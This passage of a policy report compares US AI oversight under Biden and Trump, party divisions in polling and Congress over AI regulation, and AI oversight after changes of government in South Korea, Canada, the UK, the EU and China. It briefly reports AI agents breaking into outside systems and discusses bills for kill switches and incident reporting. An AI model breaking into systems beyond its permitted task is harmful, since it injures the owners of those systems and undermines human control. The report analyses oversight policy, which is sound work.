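| Rules | Broad federal guidance gave way to a narrower focus on security, and later to controls that companies design under the accord | Voluntary promises to the White House | Binding federal safety standards for frontier models |
| Information | The mandatory reporting duty ended in January 2025 | Companies' voluntary briefings | A final rule or statute requiring regular reports |
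| Testing | A secret test of hacking ability replaced a threshold based on computing power, and more agencies became involved | CAISI's voluntary agreements with developers | A legal right to test a model before release |
| Enforcement | The Commerce Department used export controls to restrict two models | Reliance on older national security laws | A power to stop dangerous models under published criteria |
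| Incident response | The Treasury got the job of coordinating repairs to software flaws, and one company promised to report malicious activity | Companies mostly decided what to disclose | A general duty to report AI incidents promptly |

The US and China may also eventually set up an emergency mechanism for notifying each other of serious AI incidents. Bessent and the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, discussed one in September. It was not yet operating in mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

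### Was Biden's oversight much stronger?

Biden's oversight was stronger in one important respect, because companies had to answer the government's questions. If the proposed rule had taken effect, a developer planning in January 2026 to start a training run above the threshold that spring would have had to notify the Commerce Department by January 15. If officials had then sent questions about the company's security and testing on February 1, they would have had answers by early March. Under the voluntary system, the developer could have waited until the model was finished to share any information, or shared none.

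But those answers would have had limited effect. The proposal gave officials no power to delay a model or order a repair, and the public could not have used the reports because the department would have kept them confidential. The department said the threshold was higher than the computing power used to train "all or virtually all" models then in use. Biden's testing agreements were voluntary, like Trump's. Biden also never had to decide whether to pull a released model, while Trump's administration did pull one.

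Federal oversight covered a wider range of concerns under Biden. His officials had instructions to study biological weapons, discrimination and loss of control, whereas the Congressional Research Service sees a shift under Trump from AI safety toward AI security. The accord partly reverses this shift by covering biological threats and alignment, but it leaves the work to the companies.

On paper, Biden had the better system for learning about risks in advance, but it lasted less than 15 months. Calling it much stronger would require evidence that it changed how companies behaved. The commitments that Wang and colleagues scored are not that evidence, because they were voluntary and survived the change of president. Trump's accord improves on those commitments by requiring outside auditors and setting dates, and officials have already met the companies to follow up. However, the companies choose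 and pay the auditors.

### The administration's case and its critics'

The case for Trump's approach starts from competition with China. Chinese companies would not stop for an American review, so if American developers lead by six months, a 90-day wait uses up half of that lead and a 30-day wait a sixth. A country that falls behind can't set the terms on which others use the technology. In this view, delay also harms security, because defenders need the best models to find flaws before attackers do.

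Supporters also distrust voluntary schemes that officials run. Declining a "voluntary" review may hurt a company's government contracts, and officials who help choose early customers can favor one business over another. Frazier and Rozenshtein, who wanted Trump to sign the May draft, accept that this is a real danger. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, welcomed the shorter window and the bar on licensing. He had pointed out that developers once released six models in three months. At two models a month, CAISI's 30 or so staff could give each about 15 person-months of work at most, whether the window was 30 days or 90, so a longer wait would not by itself make the testing more thorough.

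Another argument is that large developers have selfish reasons to ask for rules, because rules burden small rivals more. In October 2025, Sacks accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture through "fearmongering".

The critics' best argument is that a government with no orderly way to assess models will still have to react when one frightens it, and will do so hastily, using whatever law is available. Frazier and Rozenshtein predicted this on May 26. Seventeen days later, the administration imposed export controls, by private letter, on a company that had tested its model with the government beforehand. Anthropic, which has accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, asked for a transparent statutory process based on technical facts. A published procedure would also have helped the administration by letting it show why it acted.

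Critics also say a voluntary system fails with the companies that most need checking. The Congressional Research Service notes that coverage would have gaps if a major developer declined to take part, and that the June order came with no new money. CSIS also objected to the White House chief of staff helping decide which models to review, because this could put political judgment ahead of technical expertise.

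The China argument is a good reason for a short review, but not for abolishing Biden's reporting duty, which delayed nobody and put very little burden on developers. The critics have the better case on reporting. The administration has a better answer on the longer draft window, since nobody showed what testers would have done with the extra 60 days.

### Party, events and more capable models

The 2025 revocation is the clearest effect of a change of president. Trump ended the reporting requirement within hours of taking office, so he was not responding to experience of how it worked. No new evidence had made the reports less useful, and the Commerce Department expected more companies to cross the reporting threshold over the next few years.

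In 2026, the Trump administration went from opposing most AI rules to inviting government tests, restricting two models and brokering an accord with outside auditors in about six months. The president was the same throughout, so a change of party cannot explain the shift. Mythos Preview and the later break-ins are much better explanations. These events also divided Trump's own side. Bessent took the risk seriously, Sacks opposed the draft, and Steve Bannon, a longtime Trump ally, joined more than 60 conservative figures in asking for mandatory tests.

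The administration acted in 2026 largely because of capable models and incidents, but its choice of voluntary agreements and sudden orders owed much to the people in office. Another president might have ignored Sacks's call, kept the 90 days or asked Congress for a statute.

The comparison is limited because no Democratic president has faced a model like Mythos. Biden governed when models were much weaker, so his officials' caution may not show what they would have done under pressure. They might have licensed frontier models, or they might have found, as Trump's officials did, that companies and allies objected to every binding proposal. Comparing only two presidents also can't separate the effect of party from that of the individual, since another Republican might have kept the reporting duty and another Democrat might never have imposed it.

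There is even less evidence about which approach made people safer. AI agents broke into outside systems while Trump was in office, but developers had no agents as capable during Biden's term. Biden's reporting duty might not have prevented those incidents. It set no deadline for reporting a break-in, though officials could have asked about break-ins in their quarterly questions.

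## Does party predict who supports AI regulation?

Party predicts how strongly Americans want AI regulated, but not very well. In five national polls from the summer and autumn of 2026, Democrats were more likely than Republicans to want more regulation, but most Republicans wanted it too. Politicians disagree more sharply, mainly over whether rules should bind companies and whether Congress should override the states.

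### What voters in each party want

Ipsos surveyed 4,506 adults online over the six days ending October 5, 2026, including 3,526 registered voters. Reuters' *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously* reports that 80% of Democratic voters and 61% of Republican voters supported stricter government regulation of AI.

Other pollsters asked different questions. In *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, Rutgers asked people to choose between strict regulation because of AI's risks and minimal regulation to promote innovation. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports how many people wanted more regulation. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether the government had regulated AI too little, too much or about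 the right amount. A poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, described in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, also asked about the government's performance.

| Poll (2026) | Sample | Answer counted | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rutgers, July | 5,154 adults | Prefer strict regulation | 62% | 57% | 5 points |
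| Navigator Research, October | National survey | Want more regulation | 74% | 61% | 13 points |
| Reuters/Ipsos, October | 3,526 registered voters | Support stricter regulation | 80% | 61% | 19 points |
| Annenberg, June–July | 1,320 adults | Government has done too little | 80% | 58% | 22 points |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos, October | 2,545 adults | Government is not doing enough | 80% | 54% | 26 points |

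The gap is widest when the question is about the government's record. A Democrat who says the government has done too little in 2026 may partly be judging Trump. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) shows how much such answers depend on who is president. In 2024, under Biden, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats had little or no confidence that the government could regulate AI effectively. By February 2026, the figures were 61% for Republicans and 74% for Democrats.

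That can't explain the whole gap, because Reuters asked about future rules and still found a 19-point difference. The Rutgers figure of 5 points is probably too low. Rutgers recruited its online sample by quota instead of at random, though it weighted the answers to match the population.

Differences shrink further when pollsters name a specific safeguard. A 2026 survey by AIPI, a group that campaigns for AI safety rules, found that 72% of voters in each party wanted mandatory safety tests before release, according to Tech.co's *Americans Want AI Regulation, Regardless of Political Party* (2026). Among Democrats, 88% supported a guaranteed off switch, as did 83% of Republicans. These questions mention a benefit but no drawback, so fewer people would probably agree if a test delayed a product they wanted.

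The parties differ more over America's place in the world. In June, 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats told Pew Research Center (2026) that US leadership in AI was extremely or very important. Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026), a poll of 1,002 registered voters, found that six in ten Democrats wanted to coordinate AI rules with other countries, while six in ten Republicans wanted the United States to act alone. Republicans who favor safety rules may therefore be easier than Democrats to persuade that a particular rule would help China.

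Republican voters also put little pressure on Trump over AI. In the ABC poll, 80% of "MAGA" Republicans, who make up about 60% of the party, approved of his handling of AI, as did 49% of other Republicans. That comes to about 68% of all Republicans. Since 54% of Republicans said the government was not regulating AI enough, at least a fifth must both approve of Trump's handling of AI and want more regulation.

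### Data centers and the midterms

On November 3, 2026, Democrats won both houses of Congress in what some campaigners called the "AI election". In the national exit poll of 79,668 voters, 56% called "AI and data centers" a crucial or major factor in their vote, fewer than said so of corruption (90%), the cost of living (89%), the Iran war (74%) or immigration enforcement (73%) (Townhall, *President Trump's 2024 Coalition Just Crumbled. The Exit Poll Numbers Are Stunning*, 2026). In the AP Voter Poll of roughly 100,000 people, about six in ten thought AI would do more to hurt society than help it, but only about a quarter called it crucial to their vote (Boston 25 News, *Republicans were punished in the midterms for Trump's economic policies*, 2026).

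The exit poll covered two subjects in one question. Data centers are the buildings full of computers that run AI models, and people can object to one nearby without having an opinion on whether the government should test the models. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), by survey researchers who polled 1,000 adults in August, gives people's reasons for their views in their own words. About 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% utility bills. Only 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI or the industry.

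Party matters differently for data centers. In the Annenberg poll, 69% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans opposed new data centers in their own area. Republican opposition had risen 15 points in about four months. But in a Reuters poll, 69% of Democrats and only 43% of Republicans supported limits on building data centers. Many Republicans seem to oppose data centers only in their own area.

The Talking Points Memo researchers found that people who opposed data centers were more likely to plan to vote Democratic, even after they adjusted for party, ideology and demographics. This does not show that data centers changed their votes. According to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), most Republicans opposed a new center in their area but still voted mostly for Republicans. Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that Texas Governor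 Greg Abbott and Attorney General Ken Paxton, both Republicans, turned against data centers before the election and lost anyway.

Voters approved 40 of 41 local and state measures against data centers or related facilities. This is strong evidence of what people think about data centers, but little evidence of what they think about binding safety tests for frontier models, which none of those measures would create. Frontier safety also competes with other issues for attention. In the Navigator poll, 21% of Americans put AI among the top five issues for the president and Congress, up from 7% in December 2025, while 61% chose inflation.

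### Votes and bills in Congress

Senators of both parties have voted together to protect state AI laws. In May 2025 the House passed Trump's tax and spending bill with a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Every Democrat who voted opposed the bill, and nearly all Republicans supported it. On July 1 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the clause, with only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voting to keep it. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, negotiated a shorter moratorium with Ted Cruz of Texas but then abandoned the deal. Cruz, who had led the push for a moratorium, voted to remove the clause once it was clear he would lose.

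The tally overstates how much senators agreed, since some of the 99 still wanted Congress to override state AI laws by other means. But it does show that Republican senators would not impose a moratorium on their own states without federal rules to replace the state laws it would block.

Members of the same party also disagree about AI regulation. On September 16, 2026, Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked the Senate to pass his AI Emergency Button Act by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. The bill would have required developers of advanced AI to build in a way to shut it down, but let the companies decide whether to use it. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected that the mandate could reach search engines and medical software, according to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). He offered a bipartisan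 study committee instead, which Kennedy refused. Senators never voted on the bill, though headlines said the Senate had blocked it.

In the House, members have generally written safety bills in bipartisan pairs:

- **The AI Kill Switch Act**, from Ted Lieu (a California Democrat) and Nathaniel Moran (a Texas Republican), would require developers to maintain a way to shut their systems down and let federal officials step in when a system is causing harm.
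- **The Stop Rogue AI Act**, from Mike Lawler (a New York Republican) and Josh Gottheimer (a New Jersey Democrat), would have NIST write standards for identifying and monitoring AI agents, according to Giella (2026), in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*.
- **The FRONTIER Act**, from Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who also sponsored the CAISI bill, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would require incident reports and independent audits. It would let the commerce secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. It has 11 co-sponsors from both parties, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

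Disagreement over state laws has strained Obernolte and Trahan's partnership. In June 2026 they and two more members from each party released a 269-page draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It combined safety duties and fines of up to $1 million a day with a three-year ban on state laws that regulate the development of AI models (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). After the midterms Trahan began rewriting the FRONTIER Act so that it would override only weaker state laws. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not accepted the changes.

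Counting votes by party can also mislead about who wants stricter rules. The House voted 417–3 for a Republican-backed bill on the energy costs of data centers. Senate Democrats, with four exceptions, then blocked it because it only required state regulators to consider the new standards. "We want it mandatory," said Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, as quoted in CBS News' *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs*. The Senate vote alone would make Democrats look like the party against regulating data centers.

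### The states and preemption

California Democrats split over AI regulation in 2024, when the state's Democratic legislature passed SB 1047. The bill would have required companies to write safety plans for models that cost more than $100 million to train, and to be able to shut those models down. It would also have let the attorney general sue over catastrophic harm. Nancy Pelosi and Ro Khanna, Democrats who represented San Francisco and Silicon Valley in Congress, opposed it. Elon Musk, who had endorsed Trump that summer, supported it. Governor Gavin Newsom, also a Democrat, vetoed the bill, arguing that a law aimed only at the most expensive models could give the public false confidence because smaller models might prove just as dangerous.

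A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which has lighter requirements for developers. In 2026 Khanna co-sponsored a bill to ban artificial superintelligence, and Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, won Pelosi's old seat in Congress. None of these people had changed party, but AI models had become much more capable, and SB 53 was easier for the industry to accept.

Party predicts whether a state regulates catastrophic risk from AI better than it predicts whether the state regulates AI at all. Republican-led states also regulate AI, but usually to address other problems. Utah set up an office of AI policy and passed a law in 2024 that requires some businesses to disclose when customers are dealing with AI. Texas passed a law in 2025 that forbids AI systems designed to encourage self-harm or to discriminate unlawfully. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, proposed parental controls on chatbots and limits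 on data centers. The frontier safety laws that Trahan's office listed in June come from California, New York and Illinois, where Democrats hold the governorship and both legislative chambers.

Supporters of preemption argue that developers should not have to follow fifty sets of rules for one model. Trahan's office made a similar argument in June, saying audits and whistleblower protections would work better at the federal level, with state attorneys general still able to enforce them. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, replied that the draft would turn the minimum for state AI legislation into a maximum. Since Congress has passed no frontier safety law, Carson has the stronger argument for now. His argument would be weaker if Congress enacted rules at least as strict as California's.

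Voters don't split the way politicians do over whether the federal government or the states should regulate AI. In Annenberg's survey in February and March 2026, 57% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans said the federal government should take the lead. In each party 15% chose the states, and about a third of respondents were not sure. Republican governors who oppose federal preemption of state AI laws are defending their own power to legislate, and many Democratic politicians prefer state laws because they distrust what the current president would replace them with.

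The midterms have strengthened the states' position. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats will hold 30 governorships and have taken full control of six more state governments. Democrats also won the attorney general's office in Texas, so from January a Democrat will enforce the AI law that Abbott signed.

### Who pays for the campaigns

Industry money goes to both parties. Leading the Future, a political committee, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI president Greg Brockman. It favors one light national framework over state rules, and it set up separate affiliates to support Democrats and Republicans. The first candidate it announced it would oppose was Alex Bores, the Democratic assemblyman who sponsored New York's RAISE Act. Meta created its own committees for state races.

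Public First, which campaigns for stronger rules, also works through a committee for each party. Carson and Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah, founded the group, and Anthropic gave it $20 million in February 2026. Critics who accuse Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture, such as David Sacks, can point to that gift, and Anthropic does have a commercial interest in how Congress writes the rules.

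A candidate's AI donors may indicate the candidate's views better than party does, mostly because committees choose candidates who already agree with them. Nazzaro and Frazin report that voters rejected industry-backed candidates, though many of those candidates were Republicans in a year when voters were angry about prices.

### The arithmetic of the next Congress

When the new Congress meets in January 2027, Democrats will hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats and at least 259 of the 435 House seats. Most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, which a minority can use to prevent a final vote. Overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes.

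| Step | Votes needed | Democrats | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| End a Senate filibuster | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 of 44 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 259 | 31 of about 175 |

These figures apply only if every Democrat votes yes. If five Democratic senators opposed a bill, its supporters would need nine Republicans to end a filibuster and 16 to override a veto. National Law Review reports that Democrats disagree about licensing, liability and taxes on AI, so defections are likely on the more ambitious proposals.

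Few Republicans have put their names to safety bills so far. In the Senate, Kennedy proposed the shutdown mandate, and Josh Hawley of Missouri and Democrat Chris Murphy have a bill to make companies liable when their agents hack someone. In the House, the five Republicans are Obernolte, Moran, Lawler and the two who joined the Great American AI Act draft. Even if all five won re-election, 26 more would still be needed. Some members will vote for bills they did not sponsor, so the number of supporters is higher.

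Trump said before the election that he would become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost, and he has repeatedly dismissed calls for mandatory AI rules. That leaves the proposals with very different prospects:

| Proposal | Republican support so far | Prospects |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on chip exports, added to the annual defense bill | The House speaker, Mike Johnson, supports adding them | Good, perhaps before January |
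| Writing CAISI into law | Unanimous committee vote | Good, if the budget stays small |
| Incident reports and standards for AI agents | Obernolte, Lawler | Could get 60 votes; Trump might sign a mild version |
| A required off switch or emergency power to stop a model | Kennedy, Moran, Obernolte | Could get 60 votes; an override is unlikely |
| A ban on superintelligence | No Republican sponsor among those Crowell & Moring name | Very poor |
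| Overriding stricter state laws | The White House and many in Congress | Poor, because Democrats will control the agenda |

Democrats could get around a veto by attaching AI rules to a bill that has to pass, such as the defense bill, because Trump would have to reject the whole bill to block them. Ed Mills, an analyst at the financial firm Raymond James, said that a crisis might also build enough support to overcome the president's opposition and that "the probability of legislation is much higher than people anticipate" (Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026)).

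Control of Congress matters even if no bill passes. Democratic chairs will be able to subpoena documents and question executives under oath about incidents that companies now disclose voluntarily. From January, a developer that ignores House Democrats' existing request for incident reports could receive a subpoena.

### Compared with environmental rules

Environmental policy is a strongly partisan issue. In March 2026, 91% of Democrats and 23% of Republicans told Gallup that the government was doing too little to protect the environment, a gap of 68 points (Gallup's *Americans' Rating of Environment Hits New Low*). Annenberg's similar question about AI found a gap of 22 points. In the decade Pew has asked about federal action on climate change, the gap between the parties has always been at least 51 points, according to Insurance Journal's *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame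 Climate Change* (2026).

In a group split evenly between Democrats and Republicans, guessing that everyone thinks the government is doing too little about the environment would be right 57% of the time. Guessing that only the Democrats think so would be right 84% of the time. For AI, guessing that everyone thinks the government is doing too little would be right 69% of the time, and knowing each person's party would not improve the guess, because most members of both parties hold that view.

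Overall, no other trait predicts voters' answers much better than party. In the Annenberg poll, age groups differed by at most 10 points on whether the government had done too little, and heavy AI users differed from non-users by 8, so party was the best predictor of the three. Age mattered more in the Fox poll, which asked whether regulation should put the public interest ahead of innovation. Among voters aged 65 and over, 88% said yes, compared with 66% of those under 30, while the parties were only 6 points apart.

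The content of a bill, the office a politician holds and the date often predict the politician's position better than party does. Republican senators voted to protect state laws that Republicans in the House had voted to suspend. Newsom vetoed one safety bill and signed a milder one, and Trump's administration changed its approach after Anthropic announced Mythos. Party predicts best whether politicians think federal rules should be mandatory and whether they think those rules should override stricter state ones, though Kennedy and DeSantis are exceptions.

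The parties could still divide over AI regulation. The Senate passed the Clean Air Act of 1970 by 73 votes to none, and a Republican president, Richard Nixon, signed it. In 2022 the largest climate law in US history passed without any Republican votes. AI regulation is closer to the 1970 case today, but Democrats have just won an election in which many of them campaigned against data centers, and Trahan may bring her bill forward without the Republican who helped write it.

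## What happened to AI oversight when governments changed in other countries?

South Korea passed an AI law during a presidential crisis, and it took effect on schedule under a president from the other main party. Canada's AI bill lapsed when the prime minister resigned, although his party stayed in power. So a change of party may not be the main threat to AI oversight.

### South Korea

Members of South Korea's National Assembly first proposed an AI law in July 2020 (OECD, 2026). By late 2024 they had 19 competing bills, which a committee merged into the AI Basic Act and approved unanimously on November 26 (Yulchon, a law firm). A week later the conservative president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law. The assembly impeached him on December 14 with 204 votes, four more than it needed (JURIST, *South Korea parliament approves impeachment motion against President Yoon Suk-yeol*, 2024).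 On December 26 the same assembly passed the AI law by 260 votes to 1, with three abstentions (Asia Business Daily, *Passage of AI Basic Act and Abolition of Dantong Act*).

South Korea's Constitutional Court removed President Yoon in April 2025, and Lee Jae Myung of the liberal Democratic Party succeeded him (AP's *South Korean law targeting ‘fake news’ takes effect* (2026)). Lee had little reason to attack the AI law. His party held a majority in the assembly when it passed, and Choi's *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI* describes overwhelming support from both sides. The first amendment under Lee's government, in December 2025, was also bipartisan and promoted the use of AI in public services, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Amendment Passes National Assembly*.

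South Korea's AI law took effect on January 22, 2026, but the science ministry will not carry out investigations or impose penalties for at least a year, according to *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026). After that, a company that ignores a corrective order can be fined up to 30 million won (about $20,300), which is 21 minutes of revenue for a developer that takes in $500 million a year. The law also sets safety duties for the most powerful models, but in January the government believed that no model in the world yet met the criteria.

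Companies had pressed for leniency. *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (Lee, 2026) cites a December 2025 survey in which 98% of 101 local AI start-ups did not feel ready to comply, and mentions a lawmaker's proposal to postpone the law until January 2029. The ministry had made things worse by missing its own June 2025 deadline for draft detailed rules, which it published in September. Civil society groups complain that the law does little for victims. If a chatbot turned someone's photo into a sexual image, the law would require only a label on the result.

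The leniency is hard to blame on the president's party. Legislators proposed nine amendments between June 22 and August 3, 2026, and one of the toughest, from the conservative opposition, would let the state designate and manage models that pose a serious risk to national security (안, 2026, *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*). One Democratic member wanted companies to limit in advance what their AI agents may do, and another wanted to relax the labeling rules for simple photo edits.

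The government now prefers to amend the AI Basic Act before writing new laws, according to OhmyNews' *쏟아지는 AI 입법에... 정부, 일관된 '입법 틀' 마련*. It has also set up a task force on superintelligence, which must propose ten additions to the national AI plan by June 2027. Critics said in November that the Act left unclear which companies owed which duties and lacked adequate procedures for assigning responsibility when an AI system acting on its own causes an accident (김, 2026, *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*).

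### Canada

Justin Trudeau's Liberal government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022 as part of Bill C-27, which would also have rewritten Canada's privacy law. The act would have regulated "high-impact" systems but left the meaning of that term to later regulations. Critics objected that the minister responsible for promoting the AI industry would also oversee it. In late 2023 the government proposed amendments to cover general-purpose models, and a House of Commons committee spent much of 2024 working through the bill.

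On January 6, 2025, Trudeau announced that he would resign and had Parliament prorogued. This ended the session, and unfinished government bills died with it, including C-27, which had been before Parliament for more than two and a half years. The Commons can vote to revive such bills in the next session, but Trudeau's successor, Mark Carney, called an election before the House sat again, which ruled that out.

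The Liberals, who had proposed the bill, won the election, but their new government did not plan to bring it back in full. Carney appointed Evan Solomon as Canada's first AI minister, and Solomon said in June 2025 that the country had put too much emphasis on warnings and regulation. The Canadian AI Safety Institute, launched in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years, continued without a statute.

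If C-27 had passed in 2024, Carney would have needed a majority in Parliament to repeal it, and his party fell just short of one in the 2025 election. Because it was still a bill, he could abandon it by not reintroducing it.

### The United Kingdom

In its manifesto for the July 2024 election, Labour promised binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful AI models. Keir Starmer became prime minister on July 5, ending 14 years of Conservative government. He was about to announce an AI bill in the King's Speech, which sets out a government's plans, but his officials removed it at the last minute without giving a reason, according to GZERO Media's *From Sunak to Starmer*. Campaigners still press Labour to keep its manifesto promise, as in LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025).

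The UK's AI safety bill was a modest one, meant mainly to hold nine companies to their 2023 agreement to let governments test their models before release (Jackson, 2025, *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill*). In November 2024 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said he would legislate within a year. By February, anonymous Labour sources had told The Guardian that ministers had delayed the bill to please the Trump administration. That month the US vice president, J.D. Vance, had attacked Europe's "excessive regulation" at a summit in Paris. Chi Onwurah, the Labour chair of the Commons technology committee, asked whether such criticism explained the delay.

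The UK's Labour government had not even published a consultation on AI regulation by September 2025, according to City AM's *Kendall faces tough test to rescue UK’s broken AI policy*. Neither a lack of votes nor public opinion explains the delay. Labour held 411 of the 650 seats in the Commons, and the same article cites a YouGov poll in which nearly four in five people supported an AI regulator.

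Andy Burnham, also of Labour, replaced Starmer in July 2026 and is still prime minister. He gave his AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, a seat in the Cabinet, and Narayan has since described the case for a law in several ways:

- In August he said Britain could legislate if voluntary testing stopped protecting the public (IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*).
- Around the start of October he said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", because copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier model in Britain. John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, replied that this overstated the law, since a developer that trains on unlicensed material risks a lawsuit from the owners but is not forbidden to train (Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*).
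- Later that month he promised to legislate wherever necessary. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, found no new power, timetable or duty on developers in the announcement (Woollacott (2026), in *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*).

In September the government also rejected a proposal in the House of Lords for a last-resort power to shut down a dangerous model. A spokesperson said that blocking a model in Britain would not stop people developing or misusing it elsewhere (LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’* (2026)).

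Burnham took little interest in AI at first. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* attributes his change of mind to a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions and a letter from UK AISI about the growing risks. On November 30 he told a committee of MPs that humans must always keep control of AI. He announced a Cabinet committee, which he will chair, and said he would use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on safety. The plan calls for developers to report incidents quickly and let independent experts check their work. The Prime Minister's Office's announcement, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), contains no frontier AI law but asks companies to cooperate with UK AISI. Trump, whose country is home to most of the leading AI companies, has dismissed the need for international guardrails, according to AP's *UK's Burnham warns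 the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

Some legislation is progressing in the UK Parliament. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require essential services such as hospitals and power companies to report serious attacks within 24 hours. In October the government proposed an amendment to help officials understand how AI security incidents happen (Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*). In the Lords, Lionel Tarassenko wants to use the same bill to give UK AISI statutory powers (Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*). A Labour MP, Alex Sobel, has introduced a bill to prohibit superintelligence, but bills from individual members rarely become law, and this one has no government backing (Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*).

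Ministers have a reasonable defense for relying on voluntary agreements. Narayan says that Britain is the only country outside the United States with access to almost every frontier model from the major Western companies, and that it got this access by asking. Companies might hold models back from a small market that regulated them. But Kyle's bill would have required what they had already agreed to do, and a company that would leave Britain over that could not have been relied on to keep its voluntary promise.

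### The European Union

Each of the EU's 27 national governments nominates one member of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and the European Parliament approves the members as a group. Several parties therefore always share power, and no single election can change which party runs the Commission. Ursula von der Leyen, a German Christian Democrat, has been its president since December 2019. Her Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and in November 2025 it proposed delaying a large part of the act in a package called the "digital omnibus".

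The delay applied to "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan. The rules for these systems were due to apply on August 2, 2026. Companies can show that they comply by following technical standards, but the European bodies writing those standards had missed their 2025 deadline, and several countries had not yet chosen the authorities that would enforce the rules. Without the delay, companies would have had to comply before the standards were finished.

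Business and national leaders pressed for a delay to the EU's AI Act in 2025. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, called for a pause in June. In July, more than 40 chief executives, including those of Airbus, Mercedes-Benz and the French AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. On November 18, the day before the European Commission published its proposal, France's president, Emmanuel Macron, and Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, backed a one-year delay to the high-risk rules.

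The United States also pressed the EU. In August 2025, Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. That November, his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, suggested that the US could lower tariffs on European steel if the EU softened its digital rules.

The Commission first proposed that the high-risk rules apply some months after it confirmed that the standards were ready. Parliament and the member states preferred fixed dates and agreed on them in May 2026. Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems will now apply from December 2, 2027, a delay of 16 months. Those for AI built into products such as medical devices will apply from August 2, 2028, a year later than planned. The deal also gave companies a few extra months to add machine-readable marks to the output of systems already on sale. It made one part of the law stricter by banning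 AI tools that produce sexual images of people without their consent.

The omnibus did not postpone the duties of developers of general-purpose models, which had applied since August 2025. The AI Office's powers to enforce those duties also took effect on schedule, in August 2026. This suggests that American pressure was not decisive, because these rules fall most heavily on OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The postponed rules burden European banks, manufacturers and software firms at least as much as they burden those three companies. The unfinished standards and the lobbying by European companies and governments explain the final terms better, though Washington's threats probably made a delay easier to propose.

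### China

China has developed its AI rules without a change of ruling party. The Communist Party has governed since 1949, and Xi Jinping has led it since 2012. One agency, the Cyberspace Administration, has issued most of the binding rules on AI, covering recommendation algorithms in 2022, synthetic images and audio in 2023, public generative AI services later that year, and the labeling of AI content in 2025. The agency used the same registration system for several of these rules and could work quickly. The generative AI rules took effect about four months after the first draft, whereas the EU's AI Act took more than three years to become law.

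China's AI policy changed even though its leadership did not. The agency's April 2023 draft required AI-generated content to be true and accurate. After companies complained, the final version asked them to take effective measures toward accuracy, and it exempted models not offered to the public. The government also put a comprehensive AI law on its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, then dropped it in 2025. Chinese officials worried, as European ones did, that strict rules would hold back their own companies.

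A mistake in Chinese policy is also harder to expose or correct. No opposition party can question regulators in public, the courts answer to the Communist Party, and journalists cannot freely investigate how officials use their powers. In November 2020 regulators halted the share sale of Ant Group, a financial technology company, two days before trading was due to begin. A wider campaign against technology firms followed, and no court or legislature blocked it. The leadership eased the campaign in 2022, after the economy had slowed.

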